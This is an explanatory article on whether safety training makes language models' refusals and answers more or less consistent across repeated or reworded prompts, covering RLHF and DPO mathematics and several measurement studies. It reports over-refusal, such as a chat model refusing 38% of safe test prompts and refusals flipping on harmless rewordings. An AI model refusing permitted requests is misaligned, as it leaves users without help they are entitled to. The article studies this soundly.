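# Does safety training make a language model's behaviour more or less predictable across nearby inputs?

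## What nearby inputs, predictability and safety training mean

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. In a long first stage, developers train it only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to make it an assistant. Safety training is any training after the first stage that is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, follow principles or resist manipulation. It changes what the model does on average, and may also make the model more or less consistent when a user repeats a prompt, rewords it or adds a few words.

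Someone locked out of their car might ask a language model "How can I open a locked car without the key?", "How do I break into a locked car?" or "I've locked my keys in my car. How do I get in?" The reply to one of these may not let them predict the replies to the other two. A safety-trained model might answer all three, refuse all three, or refuse only the one containing "break into". It might also refuse a question on Monday and answer the same question, worded identically, on Tuesday.

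*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) ties trust in an AI model to the ability to forecast what it will do on future inputs. Users are poor judges of their own ability to do this, though. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people predict the output of a program that labels the sentiment of a text. Adding randomness to the program made people's predictions worse, yet they rated it no less predictable. A survey of users would therefore not settle whether safety training makes a model more predictable, and somebody has to record what the model does.

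### Three kinds of predictability

Nearby inputs are prompts that differ by a small edit, which may or may not change what the prompt asks for. Because of this difference between edits, predictability comprises separate properties, and one can increase while another decreases.

Local consistency means giving the same kind of answer to nearby inputs that ask for the same thing. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this invariance, a term from mathematics. If *g* is a rewording that keeps the meaning, the model's answer to *g(x)* should match its answer to *x*. With refusals, inconsistency shows up as a flip, a change between refusing and complying when someone repeats the prompt or edits it slightly. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, distinguish how often a model refuses from how consistently it refuses. A user could learn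 to work with a model that refuses 40% of harmless requests if it refuses the same topics however they are phrased, but not if it refuses two in five phrasings of every topic.

Responses can flip even when the prompt stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reran prompts with different random seeds, at a setting that lets the model draw freely from its probabilities, and found that responses to 12% to 24% of them flipped, depending on the model.

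Sensitivity to meaning is the complementary property: when a small edit changes what the prompt asks for, the answer should change too. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. For example, it contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Anyone who knows that a Python process is a running program can predict how a good model will respond to each, even though the responses are opposite. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both test prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade.

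The remaining kind of predictability is calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, so a user can treat its confidence as the chance that an answer is correct.

A model can easily gain one of these properties by losing another. For example, a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent but has no sensitivity to meaning. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, similarly note that a model that assigns 25% to each option of every four-option question has no calibration error but is useless.

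The trade-off in those toy cases also appears in real systems. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers that other researchers had hardened against small changes to the pixels. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer on 87% of test images of handwritten digits under any change below a set size. Tramèr and colleagues then made changes below that size that led human labellers to see a different digit. On the examples they made by hand, the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time, because it had become so insensitive to small changes that it missed ones that altered the meaning.

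A model with any sensitivity to meaning has to switch from complying to refusing somewhere, and the region of prompts where it switches is the refusal boundary. Requests with both innocent and harmful uses tend to fall near it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on such requests, each in five paraphrases, and on average about a quarter of the requests drew both safe and unsafe replies.

The Lipschitz constant measures how abruptly a function's output can change. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so a small constant means a smooth function and a large one means that somewhere a small change in input produces a large change in output. Applying this to prompts requires a measure of distance between them, and shared words are a poor one. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" share most of their words, while two paraphrases may share almost none. Tramèr and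 colleagues prove that building a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. We therefore shouldn't expect a good model to have a small Lipschitz constant everywhere, but we can hope for smoothness among prompts that mean the same thing.

### What it takes to blame, or credit, the training

Measuring the effect of safety training requires running the same prompts and the same edits through one model before and after the training. If a chat model changes its behaviour on a fifth of paraphrased requests, that figure alone is no evidence that safety training caused the changes, because the model may have been worse before. Xiao and colleagues make this kind of comparison for calibration, measuring one model after text prediction, after fine-tuning on demonstrations and after preference tuning.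 Comparing one company's cautious model with another company's permissive one can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models also differ in data, size and much else.

A model's refusal rate can also change a lot without any change in its training. In Röttger and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when it ran with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words. The same model fully refused 14% without those instructions.

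Any claim that a model is sensitive to a particular kind of edit also needs a baseline that shows how often its answers change under other edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a model's answer flipped 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence, with the gender unchanged, flipped 14.1% of answers. The difference is within statistical noise, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias.

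### How developers train for safety

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts paired with the replies they want, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. Pres and colleagues point out that the objective scores each pair on its own. If the training data contain a refusal for one wording of a request and nothing for similar wordings, the objective does not compare the model's replies across them. Any consistency between those replies comes from how the network generalises.

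*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as two steps added to a fine-tuned model. In the first, the model writes two replies to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one reply to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a difference of 1 means about 73%. In the second step, developers train the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

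Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can rearrange the mathematics of RLHF so that the language model's own probabilities stand in for the scores. The training loss for a preferred reply *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected reply *y<sub>l</sub>* is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

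where σ is the logistic function, π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model as it was before. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Preference tuning is the common name for RLHF and direct methods of this sort.

Constitutional training replaces much of the human judgement with a written list of principles. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticises its own replies against a principle and rewrites them, and developers fine-tune on the rewritten versions. An AI system then compares replies for the reinforcement learning step, so no person has to label them as harmful or harmless. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*,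 reports that the company uses it directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses, and that the new version moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles.

Adversarial training deliberately goes looking for failures nearby. For each training example, an automated search finds the alteration, within some size limit ε, that does the most damage, and the model trains on that altered version. In the classifier setting of Tramèr and colleagues, the quantity to minimise is the robust error,

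$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\right],$$

the share of examples for which at least one permitted alteration Δ makes the classifier *f* wrong. With language models the alteration can apply to the prompt or to the numbers inside the network. Unlike the other four methods in their basic form, this one has neighbouring inputs written into its objective. It also inherits the problem of the over-steady digit classifier, since it treats everything within ε as meaning the same thing.

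### What preference tuning does to the odds of refusing

For RLHF one can say more, because the objective has an exact solution. Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for a reply and *r(x, y)* for the reward. The model should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right),$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is normally the fine-tuned model from which RLHF starts, which may already refuse a good deal, so it is a different "before" from the base model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

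$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions are equal. It also registers changes that a count of flips misses, such as Yang and colleagues' example of a "yes" whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible π in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) − *r*/β. Let π\* stand for the reference distribution reweighted by the reward,

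$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z(x)* is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With this substitution, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π\*) − log *Z(x)*. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*. So the optimum takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by an exponential in the reward.

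Next, compare two replies to the same prompt, a refusal and a compliant answer. Dividing one probability by the other cancels *Z(x)*, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse}|x)}{\pi^*(\text{comply}|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply}|x)}+\frac{r(x,\text{refuse})-r(x,\text{comply})}{\beta}.$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any two replies, the trained model's log-odds of giving one rather than the other equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. The same formula gives the log-odds of refusing rather than complying if all refusals of a prompt earn one reward and all compliant answers another. If rewards vary within each group, an exponentially weighted average of the group's rewards replaces the single reward.

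To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reference model refuses each of the three car prompts half the time, so its log-odds of refusal are zero. Let β be 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use for DPO. Suppose also that the reward model scores a refusal 0.3 above a helpful answer for "open a locked car without the key", 0.5 above for "break into a locked car", and 0.3 below for "I've locked my keys in my car".

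| Prompt | Reward gap | Refusals before | Refusals after | Two repeats disagree, before | Two repeats disagree, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open … without the key" | +0.3 | 50% | 95% | 50% | 9% |
| "break into" | +0.5 | 50% | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| "I've locked my keys in" | −0.3 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 9% |

Before training, any two replies disagreed half the time, whichever prompts they came from. After training, replies to "without the key" and "break into" disagree only 5% of the time, while replies to "without the key" and "I've locked my keys in" disagree 91% of the time. Training made replies more consistent within each wording and between the two wordings on the same side of the boundary, but less consistent across the boundary. The 91% disagreement is a bad failure of local consistency if all three wordings ask for the same thing, but welcome sensitivity to meaning if mentioning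 one's own keys changes the request.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a reward gap of 0.3 means that raters prefer the refusal only 57% of the time, yet the trained model refuses 95% of the time. With β at 1 and the same evenly split reference model, it would have refused 57% of the time, matching the raters. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for this effect, where a model favours the preferred reply more strongly than people did.

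β controls how steep the boundary is. If the reference model's odds stay fixed, the refusal rate as a function of the reward gap has a Lipschitz constant of 1/(4β), which is 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model stays close to the reference when β is very large, and gives only the highest-scoring replies the reference could produce as β approaches zero. Developers often use values near zero. GX-Chen and colleagues call a β of 0.001 commonly used. At that value, if two replies are equally likely under the reference, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one about 10<sup>43</sup> times likelier than the worse one. Repeating the training has a similar effect to lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* rounds, each using the previous round's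 model as its reference, have the same theoretical optimum as one round with β divided by *k*.

The exception is a gap of zero, where the reward model scores refusing and complying equally. The second term is then zero whatever β is, and the trained model refuses exactly as often as the reference model did. Training therefore leaves responses as random as before for prompts right on the boundary, but removes most of the randomness for prompts a short way off on either side.

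This matters because the reward gap often changes sharply from one wording to the next. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that should have left their rankings unchanged, and some models' accuracy fell well below random guessing. In one case, changing a few words reversed a top-ranked reward model's ranking of two replies. Dividing the gap by a small β magnifies these changes. If β is 0.1 and the reference model refuses half the time, a rewording that moves the gap from +0.1 to −0.1 cuts the refusal rate from 73% to 27%.

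Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many algorithms in use optimise substitutes for the objective. The formula also treats a reply as a single choice, although safety training can act mostly on the first few words, a pattern called shallow alignment. And it solves each prompt separately, as if the model could set its odds for "break into" without affecting its odds for "without the key". A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one wording also changes its behaviour on similar wordings. That could make the step at the boundary more gradual, or it could cause the model to refuse harmless prompts that resemble the ones raters saw.

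## Reworded ordinary questions: base models against their chat versions

Safety training also changes how a model answers ordinary questions. These are easier to study than requests near the refusal boundary, because many have a right answer that a program can check. In 2024, two research groups measured how rewording questions affected base models and tuned models (those with any training after text prediction). One group found the tuned models less sensitive to rewording, while the other often found them more sensitive. Both tested Meta's Llama 2 models, so the disagreement comes mostly from what they asked and how they measured sensitivity.

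### Whether the answer stays right

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience. Seventeen were base models and fifteen were tuned. Nine of the tuned models could be paired with a base model of the same size and pretraining, so differences within those pairs come from the tuning.

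Zhou and colleagues asked five kinds of question: adding numbers up to 100 digits long, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and doing practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They put each question in 15 wordings, drawn from or inspired by sources such as textbooks and exams. They ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences between wordings. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, with "avoidant" covering refusals, excuses and any other output that isn't an answer.

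To measure stability, they took a question and wording that a model got right, and calculated the probability that it would also be right with another randomly drawn wording of the same question. They did the same for the cases it did not get right, and averaged the two probabilities:

$$s=\tfrac12\left[P(\text{right}'\mid\text{right})+P(\text{not right}'\mid\text{not right})\right].$$

This lies between 0.5 and 1, and they rescaled it to run from 0 to 100. The rescaled score has a simple meaning. Let *q* be the share of wordings in which the model gets a particular question right, and *m* the average of *q* over all questions. Substituting these into the formula gives

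$$s=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{m(1-m)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the share of variation in correctness that comes from the question rather than its wording. A model that gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording scores 100. A model that gets every question right in half of its wordings scores 0, although both models are right half the time.

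Tuned models were generally more stable on this measure, and the improvement was largest in the GPT family. GPT-3 davinci, a base model, was very sensitive to wording even on simple addition, and managed some easy questions only with carefully chosen prompts, while the tuned GPT models were much steadier. Meta's chat models improved less, and Zhou and colleagues still describe every LLaMA model as highly sensitive. Wording still affected the tuned models in some cases, on easy questions as well as hard ones. Some wordings produced fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who picks a wording because it works on hard problems may do worse on simple ones.

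The tuned models were less predictable in other ways. They avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers accounted for much of the difference. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. This doesn't show that tuning made the models less cautious, since the base models' avoidance tended to be text that nobody could read as an answer. But a plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than an irrelevant continuation. Zhou and colleagues found that people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check, came close to being safe from this mistake.

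Zhou and colleagues also had people estimate how hard the questions were. If a model got everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, users could learn where to stop trusting it. Tuned models fitted this pattern less well than base models, because they improved mainly on harder questions and still failed some easy ones. In the LLaMA family, no model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. So tuned models answer reworded questions more consistently than base models, but it is harder to predict from a question's apparent difficulty whether they will get it right.

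### How far the probabilities move

Counting right answers has blind spots. If a model gives a different wrong answer to each wording, Zhou and colleagues' measure treats it as perfectly stable on that question. And a request such as "Describe the best way to store fresh berries" has no single right answer to count. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed a measure that needs no answer key. Take *N* wordings of one request, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub>, and record the model's reply *y<sub>j</sub>* to each. Then calculate how probable each reply would have been under each of the other wordings:

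$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}.$$

*L<sub>j</sub>* is the length of reply *y<sub>j</sub>* in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A score of zero means that each reply has the same probability under every wording. POSIX is the average of ψ over many requests.

Chatterjee and colleagues applied it to base and tuned versions of several open models. They used 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Each request came in 20 paraphrases, 20 versions with spelling errors and 20 templates. A template keeps the question's wording but changes the layout around it, for example from "Q:" to "QUESTION:".

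| Model | Open-ended, paraphrased: base | Open-ended, paraphrased: tuned | Multiple choice, new template: base | Multiple choice, new template: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.252 | 0.660 | 1.120 | 0.809 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.225 | 0.592 | 1.160 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.249 | 0.413 | 1.106 | 1.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.242 | 0.296 | 1.222 | 1.464 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.281 | 0.633 | 1.672 | 1.499 |

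On open-ended requests, paraphrasing changed the tuned model's probabilities more than the base model's in all five pairs. The base Llama-2-7B scored 0.252, which means that a new wording typically changes the probability of a reply by a factor of about 1.3 per token. The chat version scored 0.66, a factor of about 1.9 per token. Over the 30 tokens that Chatterjee and colleagues had the models write, these compound to about 1,900 for the base model and 400 million for the chat model.

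The effect of tuning on sensitivity to templates depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned version scored lower than its base model in every pair except Mistral's. Chatterjee and colleagues write that tuned versions tend to be more sensitive to other kinds of change, but their figures contain another exception. When they changed the template of open-ended requests, the tuned version scored lower than its base model in four pairs and the same in one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, new templates affected the tuned model more than its base model in four pairs out of five.

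### How both results can be right

A tuned model can keep its answer across rewordings more consistently than its base model and still get a worse POSIX score. For example, suppose someone asks a question in two wordings, the answer is a single token, and A is correct.

| | Probabilities, wording 1 | Probabilities, wording 2 | Top answer | POSIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A 0.40, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.40 | changes from A to B | 0.29 |
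| Chat model | A 0.95 | A 0.60 | stays A | 0.46 |

The base model replies A to the first wording and B to the second. Each reply has probability 0.40 under its own wording and 0.30 under the other, so both terms in the sum are |log(0.30/0.40)|, or 0.29. The chat model replies A both times, and both terms are |log(0.60/0.95)|, or 0.46. The chat model would look perfectly consistent to a user who sees only the most likely answer, and would score as perfectly consistent on Zhou and colleagues' measure. POSIX also reflects the fall in the chat model's confidence in A, which matters to anyone who samples answers or relies on the probabilities.

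Confidence also inflates the score when an answer changes. If a model goes from 95% A and 5% B to the reverse, it scores 2.94, about ten times the base model's score for the same switch in the example. Preference tuning with a small β tends to produce such lopsided probabilities, so a tuned model's POSIX score could rise even if its top answer changed no more often than before. But Chatterjee and colleagues found that the score also rose with the number of different replies a model gave.

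Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separated the variation due to wording from the variation due to random sampling. For each trivia question, they drew 12 answers from Llama-2-7B and 12 from its chat version, spread over several paraphrases, and measured how much the answers' meanings varied. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, differences between paraphrases made up 34.0% of the variance for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model on one set of questions, and 25.5% and 32.1% on another. Sampling noise alone would give about 17%. The chat model's share was higher in every arrangement they tried, and they suggest that the later training may make a model overfit to particular wordings.

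That is one possible explanation, but wording's share of the variance can also rise because the variance from sampling has fallen. If a base model had 10 units of variance from sampling and 4 from wording, and its chat version had 4 and 2, wording's share would rise from 29% to 33% although its effect had halved. Tuning often makes repeated answers more alike, so this could easily happen. Cox and colleagues' comparison shows that wording accounts for a larger share of the chat model's variation, but not that rewording a question changes the chat model's answer more.

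Some of the rise on open-ended requests may also come from chat models responding to differences in meaning. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases for POSIX, and its versions of "How much do you know about Buddhism?" included "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" and "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?" A good assistant might answer the first with a sentence about itself and the second with an account of the religion. A base model that misses the difference would look steadier. POSIX also compares strings of words, so two replies that give the same advice in different words can produce a high score, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge.

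The evidence so far suggests that after tuning, a question with one right answer is more likely to get the same verdict in each wording. But for open-ended requests, tuning makes the probability of a particular reply depend more on the phrasing. None of these studies measured how often rewording changed the content of open-ended replies in ways a user would care about.

### Which part of the training is responsible

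Much of the tuning in these comparisons was not safety training. According to Zhou and colleagues, six of the nine matched pairs compare a BLOOM model with its tuned version, BLOOMz, which had only supervised training on a mixture of tasks, with no preference tuning or safety training. The other three pairs are Llama 2 models, whose chat versions had RLHF and several kinds of safety training. The Llama 2 pairs bear most directly on safety training, and stability improved less in that family than in the BLOOM family.

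Two of the six tuned GPT models had only supervised training, and one had RLHF without separate safety training. The other three, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4, had both RLHF and safety training, along with a moderation filter on their outputs. Across all fifteen tuned models, seven had preference tuning and six had safety training. The finding that tuned models are more stable is therefore largely about the effect of teaching models to follow instructions.

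Chatterjee and colleagues tried to separate instruction training from the rest. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, with no preference tuning afterwards. They report that in most cases the developers' own chat versions were less sensitive than the FLAN versions, with multiple-choice templates as the exception. Their table has another exception, and it is the case where the chat models had looked worst:

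| Open-ended requests, paraphrased | Base | FLAN only | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.660 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.242 | 0.278 | 0.296 |

For Llama 2, training on FLAN barely changed the score, so learning to follow instructions of that kind can't explain the chat model's jump. The cause must be something else in Meta's training. It could be preference tuning or safety training, but it could also be the supervised training on conversations, which differs from FLAN in subject matter and in the length and style of replies. Mistral's score rose slightly, and training on FLAN alone produced two thirds of that increase.

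*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effects of different training stages on a related kind of sensitivity. It examines whether a model's use of a supplied passage depends on surface features of the passage, such as how many words it shares with the question. Supervised fine-tuning created the same sensitivities in all four models tested. DPO then returned them to their earlier level in one model, but amplified the sensitivity to shared words in Llama-3.1-8B, which had different preference data. The direction of the effect broadly depended on whether the preferred replies had more or less of a feature than the rejected ones. If the same holds for wording, preference tuning has no fixed effect on local consistency, and an imbalance in the examples could increase or decrease it.

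The comparison also has a problem on the base models' side, because a bare question leaves open whether an answer, another question or something else should come next. Chatterjee and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting one solved example before each multiple-choice question. Without the example, Llama-2-7B's chat model was less sensitive to paraphrase than its base model (0.135 against 0.160), but with the example it was more sensitive (0.064 against 0.035). The example also cut the base Mistral model's sensitivity to templates from 1.222 to 0.200, but the tuned model's only from 1.464 to 1.387.

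Much of a base model's instability may therefore come from ambiguity about the task, which one example in the prompt removes. Tuning also removes some of this ambiguity by training the model to answer questions. This helps users, who seldom include examples in their prompts, but it is different from making responses more consistent when the task is already clear.

### Fine-tuning on a single wording

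Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested whether training a model on one wording of a task makes it steadier on other wordings, even though the supervised objective doesn't reward that. Choi trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each model was trained on a single fixed instruction, then tested on ten paraphrases that were not in the training data. The score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks relevant passages near the top. Choi defined instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of this score across the ten paraphrases.

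| Model | Before | After training on a short instruction | After training on a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. Before training, the 1.7B model scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on the paraphrase, and afterwards it scored above 0.45 on even the worst one. The 8B model was already steady, and neither training on the short instruction nor training on the detailed one changed its sensitivity by an amount distinguishable from zero. The two results did differ reliably from each other, with the detailed instruction leaving the model more sensitive in all three training runs. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, but not a reliable one, and Mistral-7B did not show this pattern. So the wording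 of the training data can affect how a model responds to other wordings, at least in some models.

Choi's result also depended on how the model gave its answer. On a second task, judging whether products match a search, Qwen3-8B's sensitivity appeared to rise after training when it wrote out its label, from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so badly formatted answers don't explain the discrepancy. Differences this small are a reason to distrust any comparison that uses only one scoring method.

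These experiments began with models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, and the further training was unrelated to safety. The measure also compares average scores, so a model could misjudge different passages under each instruction and still look steady if it made about as many mistakes each time.

Reinforcement learning on a task can leave a much larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar wordings. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports tests of small models trained by reinforcement learning to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. One 7B model completed 95.8% of the original tasks, 13.7 percentage points more than a general-purpose model twice its size. With paraphrased instructions, most of that kind of advantage disappeared, and success rates fell by 21% to 52%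 across all the models, trained or not. The skills learned in training carried over only partly to new phrasing, but the training didn't clearly make models more fragile, since success rates for general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also fell by 43% to 46%.

### Near-identical instructions

Larger and newer models are better at this, but they still fail on small variations of instructions they can follow. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 tuned models on sets of ten closely related prompts. Each set contained one of the 541 prompts in the IFEval benchmark, which have requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words" or "no commas". The other nine were generated "cousins" of that prompt: three rephrased it, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed a requirement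 or the task around it. A model passed a set only if all ten responses met the original requirements, or the new ones where a cousin had changed them.

GPT-5, the most reliable model, passed 95.9% of the original prompts and 78.4% of the sets of ten. The figures were 61.6% and 27.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and 58.0% and 22.2% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model.

Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even for a model that ignores wording completely. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed only 66% of the sets. It actually passed 78.4%, so its failures cluster on particular sets, and knowing that it handled one prompt helps predict whether it will handle a cousin. Dong and colleagues also compared cousins with simple repetition. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1% of the original prompts, 85.6% when it had to succeed on repeated runs of the same prompt,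 and 71.0% when it had to succeed on all ten cousins. Random variation explains some of the drop, but most of it comes from changing the prompt.

Many cousins ask for something slightly different, so much of this is not strictly a failure of local consistency. For example, changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words" sets a different and harder requirement. The rephrased prompts are the fairer test, and models did better on them. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of sets made up of an original and its three rephrasings, compared with 86.5% when the three variants added a requirement and 88.7% when they changed one. Even so, GPT-5 will occasionally stop following an instruction it can handle when a user rewords the request.

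Dong and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning made wording matter more or less, but they do show that later training can make a difference. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca's general instructions, its score on the sets of ten fell slightly. When they trained it on cousin prompts, with replies that a checking program had accepted, the score rose steadily to above 45%. Those training prompts came from the same 541 originals as the test, with only exact duplicates removed, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with those tasks.

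## Refusals when a request is repeated or reworded

When a model refuses one wording of a request and answers another, the change in wording may be the reason, or the model might have switched even if the user had sent the same words twice. Measuring the effect of rewording therefore requires comparing how often the model switches between refusing and answering when a request is reworded with how often it switches when the request is repeated word for word.

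### Repeating the same request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Higher temperatures make a model's choice of tokens more random. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

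Many of these changes were between an outright refusal and a hedged, partial answer. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests got mixed labels. This share falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as complying, and to 11.4% if they count as refusing.

The 20 runs also mix temperatures, which most users never change. Larsen therefore counted how many requests got more than one label in five runs at a single temperature:

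| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The five responses to a request can differ even at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling. The hardware can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and a single changed token can change the rest of the response. Llama gave five identical responses to 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 to 18%.

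The judge, Claude, also added noise. Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to each of 154 requests, but Claude gave mixed labels on nine of them. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. If Claude was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81 flips. It was much more consistent on Llama's responses, with mixed labels on only one of 643.

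A judge's instructions can matter even more. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) measured how often six models gave harmful responses, using 12 versions of the judge's prompt. The rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across these versions. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its structure or framing moved the rates by 10.8 percentage points on average, so a ten-point difference between two studies of refusal may be due entirely to their judges.

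The flips in Larsen's data were concentrated in a few kinds of request. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text, the most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. The same was true of 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. This fits the mathematics of preference tuning, in which responses are most random near the refusal boundary. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

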